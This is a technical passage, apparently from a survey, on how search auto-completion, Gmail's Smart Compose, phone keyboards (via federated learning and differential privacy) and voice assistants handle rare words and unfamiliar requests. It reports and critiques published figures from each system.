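Here b is the initial penalty, length is the length of the text so far, and rank is the suggestion's position on the model's list of candidates. The constants α and β set how quickly the penalty shrinks. A penalty of 3 makes a token about 20 times less likely relative to the tokens that the tree allows. Early in a query, the model mostly keeps to past queries. It can write something new more easily as the text gets longer, or for suggestions further down the list.

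The guidance helped most when the query was in the log but the document was new. In this case, one small model's MRR rose from 0.440 to 0.711, while a prefix tree of past queries from all documents scored 0.525. For new queries, the larger, unguided models were still better, which makes sense because the tree contains nothing to help with them.

Online shops and app stores have also started to generate suggestions. *OneSug* (2025) describes a shopping system in which a language model writes suggestions from the typed letters, related queries, and the shopper's past searches and profile. In such systems, a fluent suggestion is useless if the shop does not sell the item.

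Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*, measured this risk in a search system at Apple. They used 50,000 prefixes from real traffic and weighted the results by how often people typed each prefix. Their new system retrieves past queries and catalogue entries and gives them to a language model, which writes the whole list of suggestions. They trained the model to prefer lists that scored well on relevance, safety, variety and expected use, and on whether the suggestions matched real items.

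| System | Answer rate | Prefixes with an unsafe suggestion | Prefixes with a suggestion that finds no acceptable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past queries only | 84.6% | 0.37% | 0.28% |
| Past queries, with generated ones to fill short lists | 97.7% | 0.79% | 0.67% |
| New system, large model | 93.0% | 0.65% | 0.49% |
| New system, small model | 93.7% | 0.72% | 0.59% |

Filling the short lists raised the answer rate by 13 percentage points and the unsafe rate by 0.42 points. Even if all the additional unsafe suggestions were for prefixes that previously got no suggestions, only about 3% of those prefixes would get an unsafe one. That may be an acceptable risk for the sake of helping with the other 97%, but a search company may consider one offensive suggestion much worse than many empty lists.

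The new system also uses different models for common and rare prefixes. The large model prepares lists for common prefixes in advance, so the search engine only has to look them up. The small model, which has higher error rates, handles rare prefixes as people type, in about a tenth of a second.

In a live test on 10% of traffic, users of the new system typed 5.4% fewer characters and accepted suggestions 3.5% more often. Yuan and colleagues do not report these results separately for rare prefixes, so the improvement could have come mostly from better suggestions for common ones.

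### Fixed replies and generated sentences in email

Gmail's first feature of this kind, Smart Reply, offers short answers to an incoming message. A neural network uses the message to assign a probability to each reply on a list, which Chen and colleagues describe as relatively small and curated by people. The network can process a message unlike any in its training data, but its answer always comes from the same list. A fixed list keeps out nonsense and offensive text. However, no general-purpose list is likely to contain the answer if a colleague asks which of two unusual job titles should go on a business card.

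Smart Compose, which Chen and colleagues described in 2019, generates a continuation word by word while the user types, instead of choosing from a list of replies. For English, the engineers trained it on 80% of about eight billion messages, and it chooses from the 50,000-word vocabulary described earlier. At each step it extends several partial suggestions with their most likely next words, then keeps only the best. It stops when it reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length.

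When the typed text is ambiguous, the subject line and the previous message can determine the right completion. For example, when a user types "I will work on T", Smart Compose suggests "Thursday" if the previous message says "Thursday is great!" and "Tuesday" if it says "Tuesday is great!". Adding the subject line and the previous message to a small model's input reduced its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by about 12%.

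Smart Compose shows its best suggestion only if a length-adjusted score passes a confidence threshold. Without the adjustment, short suggestions would have an advantage, because each additional word multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. For example, a five-word suggestion with a probability of 0.8 at each word has a total probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 of a one-word suggestion with that probability. Averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities corrects for this. The five-word suggestion then scores the equivalent of 0.8 per word and the single word 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would allow the longer suggestion and block the shorter one.

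A threshold like this prevents many wrong suggestions, including many in rare cases. If a sentence could continue in a hundred ways, each continuation gets a low probability, so the program shows no suggestion.

Chen and colleagues set all models to the same answer rate and measured ExactMatch, the share of suggestions identical to what the user wrote. The small model's ExactMatch was 85% for one-word suggestions but 32% for five-word suggestions. The measure is strict, so if the user wrote "look forward to meeting you", the suggestion "look forward to seeing you" counts as a complete failure, though many people would have accepted it.

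### Gains that users may not see

A much larger model with a newer design had about 30% lower perplexity than the small one, and its overall ExactMatch was 67.7%, compared with 67.0%. But it took about four times as long to produce a suggestion. Gmail needed 90% of requests to take less than 60 milliseconds, so Chen and colleagues chose the simpler design.

They suggest that most of the improvement in perplexity came in places where the model had little confidence, so Smart Compose would probably have shown nothing anyway. This is plausible because perplexity covers every word in the test emails, while ExactMatch covers only suggestions that pass the threshold. A better model might raise the probability of an unusual word from one in 10,000 to one in 100. That would improve perplexity considerably, but one in 100 is still far too low for a suggestion.

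Their results also fit another explanation. The larger model did much better on five-word suggestions, with an ExactMatch of 44% compared with 32%, but most suggestions are short, so this gain has little effect on the overall figure. Telling the two explanations apart would require separate perplexity figures for places where the program shows a suggestion and places where it doesn't, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

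If their hypothesis is right, engineers who choose models by ExactMatch have little reason to improve predictions of rare text. Users gain nothing from those improvements until the probabilities pass the threshold, and until then a faster model looks just as good.

### Personal words and pieces of words

Some words are rare in general but common for one person. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small additional model for each user on the emails that person had sent in recent months. It is an n-gram model with Katz backoff, the method from the 1980s, because such a model is small and needs little data. They combined its probabilities with those of the shared model:

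P(word) = α × P(word in the user's emails) + (1 − α) × P(word in everyone's emails).

This is the same mixture as in a cache model, but it uses months of sent email instead of the last few hundred words. In tests on past emails, accuracy was highest when α was 0.4. With that weight, a project name that has a probability of 0.5 in the user's own model and almost zero in the shared one has a combined probability of about 0.2. On a test account, the shared model completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group?", while the combined model suggested "smartcompose?".

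After launch, users accepted suggestions about 6% more often and ExactMatch rose by about 10%, both in relative terms. The personal vocabulary includes only words the user has written a minimum number of times, so it does not help with a name the user is writing for the first time.

Chen and colleagues wanted a single model for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Covering the rare words of four languages would have required a very large vocabulary and made the model too slow, so they used subword units, or pieces of words. The model keeps common words whole and builds rarer ones from shorter pieces. "Smartcompose", for example, could consist of "smart" and "compose". A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces can therefore produce far more than 50,000 words.

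To find out what this cost in accuracy, they compared three models for each language. The table gives their ExactMatch scores.

| Language | Messages in the data | Whole words | Pieces, one language | Pieces, all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 billion | 75.9% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| French | 2 billion | 70.8% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Italian | 1 billion | 70.5% | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| Portuguese | 2 billion | 69.0% | 72.2% | 72.7% |

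Whole words did better in every language except Portuguese. In Chen and colleagues' table, the shared model is effectively tied with the one-language piece models in French and Italian, leading by a tenth of a percentage point or less, although they write that the one-language piece models also beat it in those languages.

The additional data from similar languages, which they credit for the Portuguese result, can explain only a small part of it. Switching from words to pieces gained 3.2 points without any data from other languages, and adding the other languages gained less than half a point more. Italian had the least data and should have benefited most from sharing, but it gained almost nothing.

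These scores don't measure how well word-piece models handle rare words. ExactMatch covers only suggestions that pass the threshold, and a rare word seldom does. Perplexity was also lower for the whole-word models, but it isn't directly comparable between these models because their vocabularies differ. Chen and colleagues released the shared model for all four languages, partly because one model is easier to maintain than four.

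### Suggestions that the engineers blocked

In testing, when someone wrote "I am meeting an investor next week", the model suggested "Did you want to meet him". When the sentence mentioned a nurse, it suggested "her". Neither sentence gives the person's gender, so the model was relying on patterns in past emails. A confidence threshold is a poor defence against this error, because if most past emails about investors use "him", the suggestion can get a high score even when the investor is a woman.

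Chen and colleagues removed all suggestions that contained a gendered pronoun. The rule is reliable, but it also blocks correct suggestions, such as "her" in an email where the writer has already mentioned Ms Jones. It misses stereotypes expressed without a pronoun, and the engineers could write it only because they had noticed the problem. No one on the project could read the emails in the training data, so they had to find such problems by testing the model.

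They also tested the shared model to make sure it had memorised only phrases that several people use. This protects a password or a private remark that appears in one person's email. It also excludes harmless phrases that only one person writes, so only Smart Compose's personal model can learn them.

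## From 2017: phone keyboards that learn new words without collecting messages

Gmail's engineers could train Smart Compose on billions of emails because Google's servers already stored them. A phone keyboard maker has no such archive. People type into other companies' messaging apps, notes and banking forms, and sending all of that to a server would copy some of the most private text they write. In 2017 Google began training parts of Gboard on the phones themselves, and keyboard makers have since found ways to learn missing words without identifying who typed them. These methods find words that many people type but mostly miss words that few people type, partly by design.

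### How a missing word becomes a wrong word

Fingers often land on the wrong key, so a keyboard has to infer which word the user meant. In the usual method, which *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* describes, the software gives each word on its list a score:

score = P(taps | word) × P(word).

The first factor is the probability of these taps if the user meant that word, which depends on how close each tap was to the right key. The second comes from the language model.

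Suppose someone correctly types the surname "Hird" (the numbers here are invented). The taps have a probability of 0.9 if the user meant "Hird" and 0.01 if the user meant "bird" but hit H instead of the neighboring B. If the language model gives "Hird" a probability of 1 in 100,000 and "bird" 1 in 10,000, "Hird" scores nine times as much as "bird", and the keyboard keeps it. If "Hird" is not on the keyboard's word list, the keyboard may still allow it as an unlisted string of letters, but with a probability of, say, 1 in 100 million. "Bird" then scores about 110 times as much as "Hird", and the keyboard changes a name that the user typed correctly.

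A longer list would prevent this, but language models for phones usually have to fit into one to ten megabytes. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of about six megabytes for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard. The model represents each of 20,000 words by 128 one-byte numbers, which takes 2.6 megabytes in total. Representing 64,000 words this way would take 8.2 megabytes, more than the whole model.

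Keeping typos off the list matters most for people who type by sliding a finger across the keys, because "referred" and the misspelling "reffered" follow the same path and only the language model can distinguish them.

Words outside the vocabulary remain a problem even with large language models. *KeySense* (2026) describes a system that uses one to correct ten-finger typing on touchscreens, and reports that the system has trouble with such words, especially the first time they appear.

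### Languages that outgrow any list

An English keyboard that lists "summer" and "day" can handle "summer day". German writes the same thing as one word, "Sommertag", which needs its own entry. Speakers make up such compounds freely, so no list can contain them all. Google's German list had "Versicherungsvertreter" (insurance salesman) but not "Versicherungsvertreterin" (insurance saleswoman). A keyboard may split an unlisted compound in two and, if one of the parts is also missing from the list, may change that part into a different word.

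Google's engineers first tried rejoining the halves of split compounds. In simulated typing, this reduced word errors by 12% in Finnish but by less than 2% in German, where many compounds contain linking letters that turn the first part into a non-word, as when "Versicherung" becomes "Versicherungs-". They then stored the parts of compounds as separate entries, with rules that allow "football" and "baseball" but not "basebase". Word errors fell by 16% in Dutch and 20% in Danish and German, and the new word lists were slightly smaller than the old ones.

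Polysynthetic languages build words from so many meaningful parts that one word can express what takes a sentence in English. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues, 2020) compared translations of the same texts, including the parliamentary record of Nunavut in northern Canada.

| Text | Language | Length in words | Distinct words | Average distance to the next new word |
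|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunavut parliamentary record | Inuktitut | 10.9 million | 1,563,883 | 7 words |
| Nunavut parliamentary record | English | 20.4 million | 59,234 | 344 words |
| Bible | Central Alaskan Yup'ik | 0.57 million | 138,320 | 4 words |
| Bible | English | 1.06 million | 22,201 | 43 words |

A list of 128,000 words, the upper end for a typical keyboard, could not hold even the vocabulary of the Yup'ik Bible. The Inuktitut count is probably somewhat inflated because members of the assembly speak several varieties of the language, but that can't explain a 26-fold difference. These languages are extreme, but English is not typical either. Schwartz and colleagues write that Finnish and Turkish, which engineers often treat as extreme, are closer to the average among the world's languages.

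Small languages usually also lack the text from which to count words. Hämäläinen, Rueter and Alnajjar (2026), in *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages*, built word lists for Erzya, Moksha, Komi-Zyrian, Livonian and Skolt Sami, which are all related to Finnish. Their collections of text ranged from five million words of Komi-Zyrian down to 3,000 of Livonian. They took dictionary words and used existing grammar programs to generate most of the forms of each one. To rank the results, they estimated the probability of each form as

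P(form) ≈ P(part of speech) × P(dictionary word | part of speech) × P(ending | dictionary word, part of speech).

The first and last factors come from the language's own texts. For the middle one, Hämäläinen and colleagues translated Finnish words and borrowed their frequencies, assuming that a common word in Finnish is probably common in Livonian too. They weakened this assumption by raising the Finnish frequencies to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a word 100 times as common as another in Finnish gets only ten times the weight. If a word appears often enough in a language's own texts, its counts there replace the Finnish ones.

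The method gives a plausible rank to words that no available text contains, which counting can't do. An earlier Livonian keyboard offered only dictionary forms, like an English keyboard that suggests "go" but not "went". But the new lists don't account for the preceding words, so the keyboards can complete a word but not predict the next one. The grammar programs also can't produce a surname or a new loanword until someone enters its stem. Hämäläinen and colleagues report no tests with users.

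### Training on the phone

Speakers of larger languages type plenty of text, but it is stored on their phones. In federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone adjusts its copy to predict the text stored on it, then sends back the adjusted model, or just the changes, without the text. The server averages these updates, giving more weight to phones with more data, and sends the new model to another group. Phones usually take part only while charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so training doesn't drain the battery.

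Gboard first used federated learning to choose which searches to suggest. VentureBeat's *Following Apple, Google tests differential privacy in Gboard for Android* (2017) quotes Google's researchers as saying that the phone stored the context of each suggestion and whether the user tapped it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can hide each phone's changes to the model from the server and reveal only the sum across many phones. But *Two Models are Better than One* argues that federated learning alone does not keep what people type private from the company running it.

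Even a sum over many phones may contain a secret. If one user types a password every day and the finished model suggests it to strangers, it doesn't matter that the training took place on a phone. Differential privacy limits this risk by making the result depend very little on any single contribution. Let S and S′ be two sets of data that differ in one contribution, let A be the analysis, and let O be any set of possible results. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

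Pr[A(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in O] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one contribution can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, one contribution can raise a probability by at most about 11%, ignoring δ. If ε is 10, one contribution can multiply a probability by up to about 22,000, so the guarantee provides little protection by itself. Engineers usually meet the condition by capping how much each person contributes and adding random noise.

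The same ε can describe very different levels of protection, depending on where noise is added and what counts as one contribution. In local differential privacy, each phone adds noise before sending anything, so the guarantee holds even against the server. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes using this form to learn which new words are trending on its keyboards. In central differential privacy, the server adds noise to the total, or many phones' noisy reports are mixed together, and the guarantee covers people who see only the result. A contribution can be one typed word or everything a person typed. Protecting a single word is easier, but someone who types the same private word many times gets less protection. Gboard's language models gained formal guarantees in 2022, five years after the first federated training, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training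 for production on-device language models*.

### A model that spells out new words

Federated learning can improve predictions for words already in the keyboard's vocabulary, but engineers who can't read the messages still don't know which words to add. In 2019, *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* proposed training a model on only the missing words, to predict each letter from the letters before it. Engineers then sample millions of words from the trained model, and the words that appear most often should be the missing words that users type most often.

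The engineers could check this on public Reddit comments, which they divided by author to imitate separate phones. The comments contained 19 million distinct missing words, which occurred 259 million times in total. After 100 million random spellings, about 91% of the model's 100,000 most frequent words were real missing words from the data. The rest were strings it had "daydreamed". The model produced 81% of the 100,000 most common missing words. These are only about half a percent of the distinct missing words, so the test gives almost no information about the rare ones. Sampling is also likely to miss rare words. A word that accounts for one in a billion of the model's spellings has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 million.

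On real phones, the engineers had no list of true words to check the model's output against. They could only look at the output itself, which included "srry", "sumthin", the misspelling "tommorow", and "kavanaugh", a name in the news at the time. Someone has to review such a list by hand. The model was also trained without differential privacy, so there was no formal guarantee that it wouldn't memorise a private word and spell it out.

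### Finding "COVID-19" one letter at a time

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that counts words instead of generating them. The server builds a prefix tree, like those search engines use to store past queries, but must do so without seeing anyone's words.

The server begins with single characters. In the first layer, 500,000 phones vote for two-character beginnings, and a phone whose user has typed "COVID-19" can vote for "CO". The server keeps up to 10,000 of the most popular beginnings and sends them to 500,000 different phones. If "CO" is among them, phones in the second layer can vote for "COV". If the server keeps "COV", a phone in the third layer can vote for "COVI" without revealing the rest of the word. Each layer uses new phones, and the process can reach "COVID-19" in the seventh. In the eighth,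 phones vote on whether the word ends there. If too few phones vote for a beginning, the server drops it, and no later phone can vote for anything that starts with it.

A phone takes part in only one layer and votes for at most 60 of the missing words that its user typed over 60 days. The tree has 15 layers, so it can't find words longer than 15 characters. Nearly all English words fit within that limit, but some German words don't, such as "Versicherungsvertreterin", which has 24 characters.

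The votes are also noisy. With 10,000 beginnings and 100 possible next characters, a layer can have a million candidates. Google set the local ε to 10. At that setting, the formula in Sun and colleagues' paper gives 46 candidates for a phone to send with each vote, and the true one is among them only about half the time. The server can't tell from one phone's message which candidate is real, or whether any is, but the common beginnings stand out when it adds up all the messages. For people who see only the totals, ε falls to 0.315 for each word, so one vote can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 37%.

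To choose the settings, Sun and colleagues tried to rediscover words that were already in Gboard's English vocabulary but were rarely used. When each phone voted for its user's most frequent words, the tree found words that made up 77.1% of all use of the target words. Letting each phone choose at random from the eligible words raised this to 83.1%, presumably because people's most frequent words are much the same, so voting for them concentrates the votes on a few words. Building two trees, with half as many phones for each layer, raised it to 92.1%. The second tree excluded everything in the first, so phones didn't vote again for words that the server already had.

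For the real search, the engineers built two trees with 15 million users. The words they found covered 16.8% of the occurrences of missing words in a test group. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) reports a similar figure, 17.5%, for Indonesian.

The gap between 92.1% and 16.8% has several causes. The real search used each phone's most frequent words, a method that had scored only six percentage points lower in the trials. The larger cause is probably that the trials searched for a fixed list of correctly spelled words, each known to many people. Missing words in real typing include every typo, surname and private joke, and most of these are far rarer than anything on the trial list. The 16.8% figure therefore understates how well the search found useful words, since an ideal keyboard would not add the typos. Some of the words it found are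 also of doubtful use. Along with "dragonborn" and "afternoonish", the trees contained "Soooooo", "athena" without its capital letter, and the Spanish words "quede" and "tiene".

### Why the rarest words drop out

The noise added to protect users also makes rare words harder to detect. In each later layer, 500,000 phones send 60 reports each, or 30 million in total, and phones with fewer than 60 eligible words send dummy reports to reach 60. If each report names 46 of a million candidates, a candidate that nobody typed gets about 1,365 votes by chance, typically give or take 37. The server keeps the top 10,000 candidates, or 1%. Chance alone puts 1% of candidates above roughly 1,450 votes, so a real candidate needs about 85 votes more than the chance average. Each phone on which the word was typed adds only half a vote on average, so the word needs about 170 such phones for an even chance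 of surviving one layer.

That is one phone in 3,000. Words that fewer people typed in those 60 days will usually disappear, and a word has to survive every layer. In the formal version of this limit that Sun and colleagues give, a word with fewer than 45 contributions has at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results. They present the limit as a privacy protection, which it is, since a surname that 20 people type or a password that one person types should not reach the engineers. But the server can't distinguish a harmless rare word from a secret, so it drops both. A rare word can then enter the keyboard only through a personal dictionary on the user's own phone, as in T9.

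Lower thresholds are possible if phones don't have to add so much noise themselves. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a replacement for the prefix tree. Phones encrypt the new words and upload them whole. Only a published program can decrypt them, inside a part of a server's processor that even the system's administrators cannot open. The program counts the words, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words above a threshold. One phone's data for a week can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of three. This guarantee depends on the processor's security, and Van Overveldt and Ramage acknowledge that attackers may find ways to extract information from such chips.

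The older method took weeks and often found nothing in languages with few users. The new one found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Van Overveldt and Ramage do not say what share of missing-word use these account for, so the result can't be compared with the earlier 17.5%. Any fixed threshold is also harder for words in a small language to meet. If a word had to appear on 50 phones, one in 200,000 users would need to use it in a language with ten million users, but one in 100 would in a language with 5,000, about the number of people who speak Chukchi in the Russian Far East. For such languages, grammar rules and dictionaries will probably remain the better source of words.

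### SwiftKey: recent text and small gains

Microsoft's engineers have samples of what SwiftKey users type, with names and other entities replaced by a placeholder. Privacy rules prevented them from training on samples from after 2018, and Abouelenin and colleagues write that the models therefore handled recent text poorly. A model trained only on text from 2018 or earlier could hardly have learned to predict "COVID". The engineers later used differential privacy to train on newer samples, from up to 6.8 million users in the 2025 work.

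Their ε was 14, which allows one person's data to multiply the probability of a result by up to 1.2 million. The actual effect may be far smaller, but the formal guarantee is weak. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly once there was enough data. With 1.9 million users, the model predicted the next word correctly 16.3% of the time on short samples of real typing, compared with 17.1% without the privacy protection. With 6.8 million users, the two figures were 17.2% and 17.3%. These averages may hide a larger loss for rare words. The training caps each user's influence, so a word that only a few people type has little effect on the model, and the noise can drown out that effect.

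Abouelenin and colleagues also counted the words missing from lists of different lengths. The last column adds a backup list of 64,000 words, which stores only how common each word is, regardless of the words before it.

| Words in the main model | Missing words | Missing words with the backup list |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58.1% | 24.7% |
| 20,000 | 37.8% | 23.9% |
| 64,000 | 24.7% | 23.6% |

The table almost certainly counts distinct words instead of occurrences, although Abouelenin and colleagues do not specify. If so, the list of 64,000 words lacked a quarter of the distinct words in the test, not a quarter of everything people type. The test contained about 19,000 distinct words, so a list of 10,000 had to miss at least 47% of them, and the table's figure of 58% is plausible. As a share of all typing, 58% would be far too high, since the 1,000 most frequent words covered 82% of the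 Sherlock Holmes stories. The share of typed words that users find missing must therefore be much smaller than the percentages in the table. However, the placeholders probably removed most names from the test, and names are among the words that people most often find missing.

The new model, with a list of 20,000 words, had a next-word accuracy of 28.8% on a test set of longer sentences, compared with 26.7% for the existing SwiftKey model, which had a list of 10,000. Most of the benefit disappeared in live use. The table shows the edit rate, Microsoft's measure of typing errors, by how long people had used the keyboard. Abouelenin and colleagues do not give the unit of time, but it is probably days.

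| Time as a user | Edit rate, old model | Edit rate, new model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 7.34% | 7.21% | down 0.13 |
| 4–7 | 6.68% | 6.70% | up 0.02 |
| 8–14 | 6.53% | 6.54% | up 0.01 |
| 15–90 | 6.25% | 6.23% | down 0.02 |
| Over 90 | 5.68% | 5.68% | none |

They attribute the pattern to SwiftKey's personal model, which learns each user's words and soon matters more than the shared model. That fits the figures, because the rate falls much more between new and long-term users than between models. But some of that fall could come from people who stop using the keyboard because it serves them badly. The gain for new users is only 0.13 percentage points, and without margins of error it is hard to rule out chance. If the explanation is right, a better shared vocabulary mostly saves people from having to teach the keyboard words that could have been included from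 the start.

### Reaching more phones

Federated learning has its own coverage problem because it learns only from the phones that take part. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many phones took part in training a Japanese Gboard model. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were at some point charged, plugged in and on Wi-Fi, but only 8.5 million, or 23.9%, contributed to training. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished, for example because someone unplugged the phone.

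Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so the quarter that contributed was not random. If the owners of the favored phones write differently from other people, for example because they work at night, the model will learn their words better.

Google's new system moves the training to sealed processors like those that count new words. Phones encrypt their training text and upload it in one step, which is rarely interrupted. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, each about equally often. "Federated" training now means that the text leaves the phone, so users have to trust the encryption and the processor instead of relying on the text staying on their device. In return, outsiders can inspect the programs that are allowed to decrypt the text, whereas they could not inspect the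 old system's server software.

Having all the uploads in advance also reduces the noise needed to protect privacy. The privacy loss grows with the number of times each phone's data is used in training, so the system spreads the uses as evenly as possible. An English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, which required 32.5 million uses. With 11.8 million uploads available, the system used each one at most three times, whereas the old system had used some phones' data eight times. The new system needed only a little over half as much noise for the same level of privacy.

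### Whether an average can show a gain on rare words

Daly and colleagues then tested an English model from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified did not change. The new model's privacy budget, the limit on total privacy loss from training, was one third of the existing model's, and training took three weeks instead of two months. The test met its goal of checking that stronger privacy did not make typing worse, but it does not show whether reaching more phones, with less noise, helped with rare words.

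In an invented example, rare words make up 2% of typing, and users modify 30% of them but only 4% of common words, so the overall rate is 4.52%. If the new model cut the rate for rare words by a fifth, to 24%, the overall rate would fall to 4.40%. With millions of phones, that difference should be visible. But if the rate for common words also rose from 4% to 4.12%, the overall rate would stay at about 4.52%. An unchanged overall rate is therefore evidence against a large gain on rare words with no change on common words, but it can't rule out a smaller gain, or a large one offset by a slight loss on common words.

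A big enough improvement in vocabulary can show up in average results. Google worked with the Real Academia Española, which maintains the standard Spanish dictionary, to add missing words to Gboard for users in Spain, including names of people and places, technical words such as "dopamina", and verb forms specific to Spain, such as "cuidáis". Sun and Sun report that the share of missing words fell by 7.3%, that users typed faster, and that they changed fewer words after entering them. They credit the larger vocabulary, but the engineers also retrained the models, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

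Modification rates also miss the errors that users don't notice. If the keyboard changes "Hird" to "bird" and the user sends the message without noticing, the word counts as unmodified, just as a correct word would. A change to the keyboard that made miscorrections harder to notice would therefore lower the rate and look like an improvement.

Measuring rare and common words separately would give a clearer answer, much as splitting SwiftKey's results by how long people had used the keyboard showed a possible gain that wasn't visible in the total. Each phone could group its own words by frequency, count how many in each group its user had to fix, and report only those totals, without revealing what anyone typed. The counts would miss errors that nobody noticed, but they would include words typed by only one person, which a search for new words has to leave out.

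## From 2017: recognising requests an assistant was not built for

Someone whose keyboard dictionary lacks a word can still type it letter by letter. Users of a voice assistant such as Alexa have no such workaround, because the assistant can carry out only the actions its developers programmed. If a user asks for anything else, the assistant should say it can't help. But the usual design matches every request to one of these actions, so the assistant may do something the user never asked for.

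### Sorting every request into a known category

Alexa first turns speech into text. A classifier then chooses the user's intent, meaning the action they want, from a fixed list, and other software picks out details such as a song title. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "play despicable me", which Alexa interprets as a request to play music from an album of that name.

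The classifier computes a raw score z for each intent and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(intent) = e^(z of that intent) / sum of e^z over all intents.

Suppose a banking assistant has three intents: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting a lost card. A user asks who won last night's match, and the raw scores are 2, 0 and 0. The probability of "balance" is then 7.39/9.39, or 79%, and the assistant reads out the user's balance. The three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the user says, and the exponential turns a small lead in the raw scores into a large lead in probability.

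Developers can add a category for out-of-scope requests, but they then need examples of such requests, and no set of examples can represent everything people might ask. Alternatively, they can score how unfamiliar each request looks and reject those that score above a threshold, much as Smart Compose withholds low-confidence suggestions.

### Two scores for unfamiliar requests

The simplest score uses the probabilities that the classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the highest one:

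score = 1 − highest class probability.

The question about the match would score 0.21. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against treating the highest probability as the chance of being right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the score could still separate most of the noise from the digits.

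They measured this separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For out-of-scope detection, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request scores higher than a randomly chosen in-scope one. If two out-of-scope requests score 0.6 and 0.3, and two in-scope requests score 0.4 and 0.1, the out-of-scope request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

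The AUROC was 90% for the digits and noise. It ranged from 75% to 95% when Hendrycks and Gimpel trained text classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, it was 80% on tweets but 61% on blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The score therefore works worst on unfamiliar text that resembles the training data.

Another score measures how far a request is from the training examples. Before a neural network classifies a request, it converts the text to a vector, or list of numbers, and requests with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used this approach on images. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied it to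 requests:

score = smallest value, over all intents c, of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c).

Here v is the request's vector, μ_c is the average vector of the training examples for intent c, and Σ describes how much the examples vary around their averages. If the numbers in the vector vary independently, the formula squares each number's difference from the average, divides it by that number's variance, and adds up the results. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the score if the number's standard deviation is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5.

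The question about the match shows why distance can help. Its top probability is high because "balance" fits slightly better than the other two intents, although none fits well. The distance score would be high if the question's vector were far from all three averages.

### Why a probable sentence can still be unfamiliar

A language model trained on past requests can give high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, so a system that rejects only low-probability requests can miss them. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But 100 heads would come up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many mixed sequences. If it did come up, it would be sensible to conclude that someone had changed the coin.

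In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that the same difference between probable and typical inputs explains failures with images. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens especially when the unfamiliar data is simpler. Text probably has a similar problem. A model trained on banking requests may give "what is it" a higher probability than "reschedule my mortgage overpayment", because short strings of common words are probable in almost any context.

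A more accurate model would not necessarily help. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that for continuous data, changing the scale of measurement can change which inputs have the highest probability density. This argument doesn't apply directly to words, which are discrete, but the coin example shows that even a perfect model of discrete data can fail.

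One remedy is to divide the request's probability by the probability a second model gives it, where the second model is trained on the same training requests with random words mixed in. The second model should learn mostly how common the words are, so the ratio should show whether the request makes sense for this assistant. Podolskiy and colleagues found that the second model can still learn much of the meaning, which makes the ratio less useful.

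### A test with realistic out-of-scope requests

Early tests often took their unfamiliar text from an unrelated dataset, which made it easier to detect. But real users make unsupported requests that sound like things the assistant might do. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected such requests in a dataset now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests for 150 intents, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 requests that match none of them, such as "create a contact labeled mom".

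Paid workers wrote the requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write one for a known intent. Others came from prompts on new topics, although only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope. Larson and colleagues kept each worker's in-scope requests together in either the training or the test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by learning one person's phrasing.

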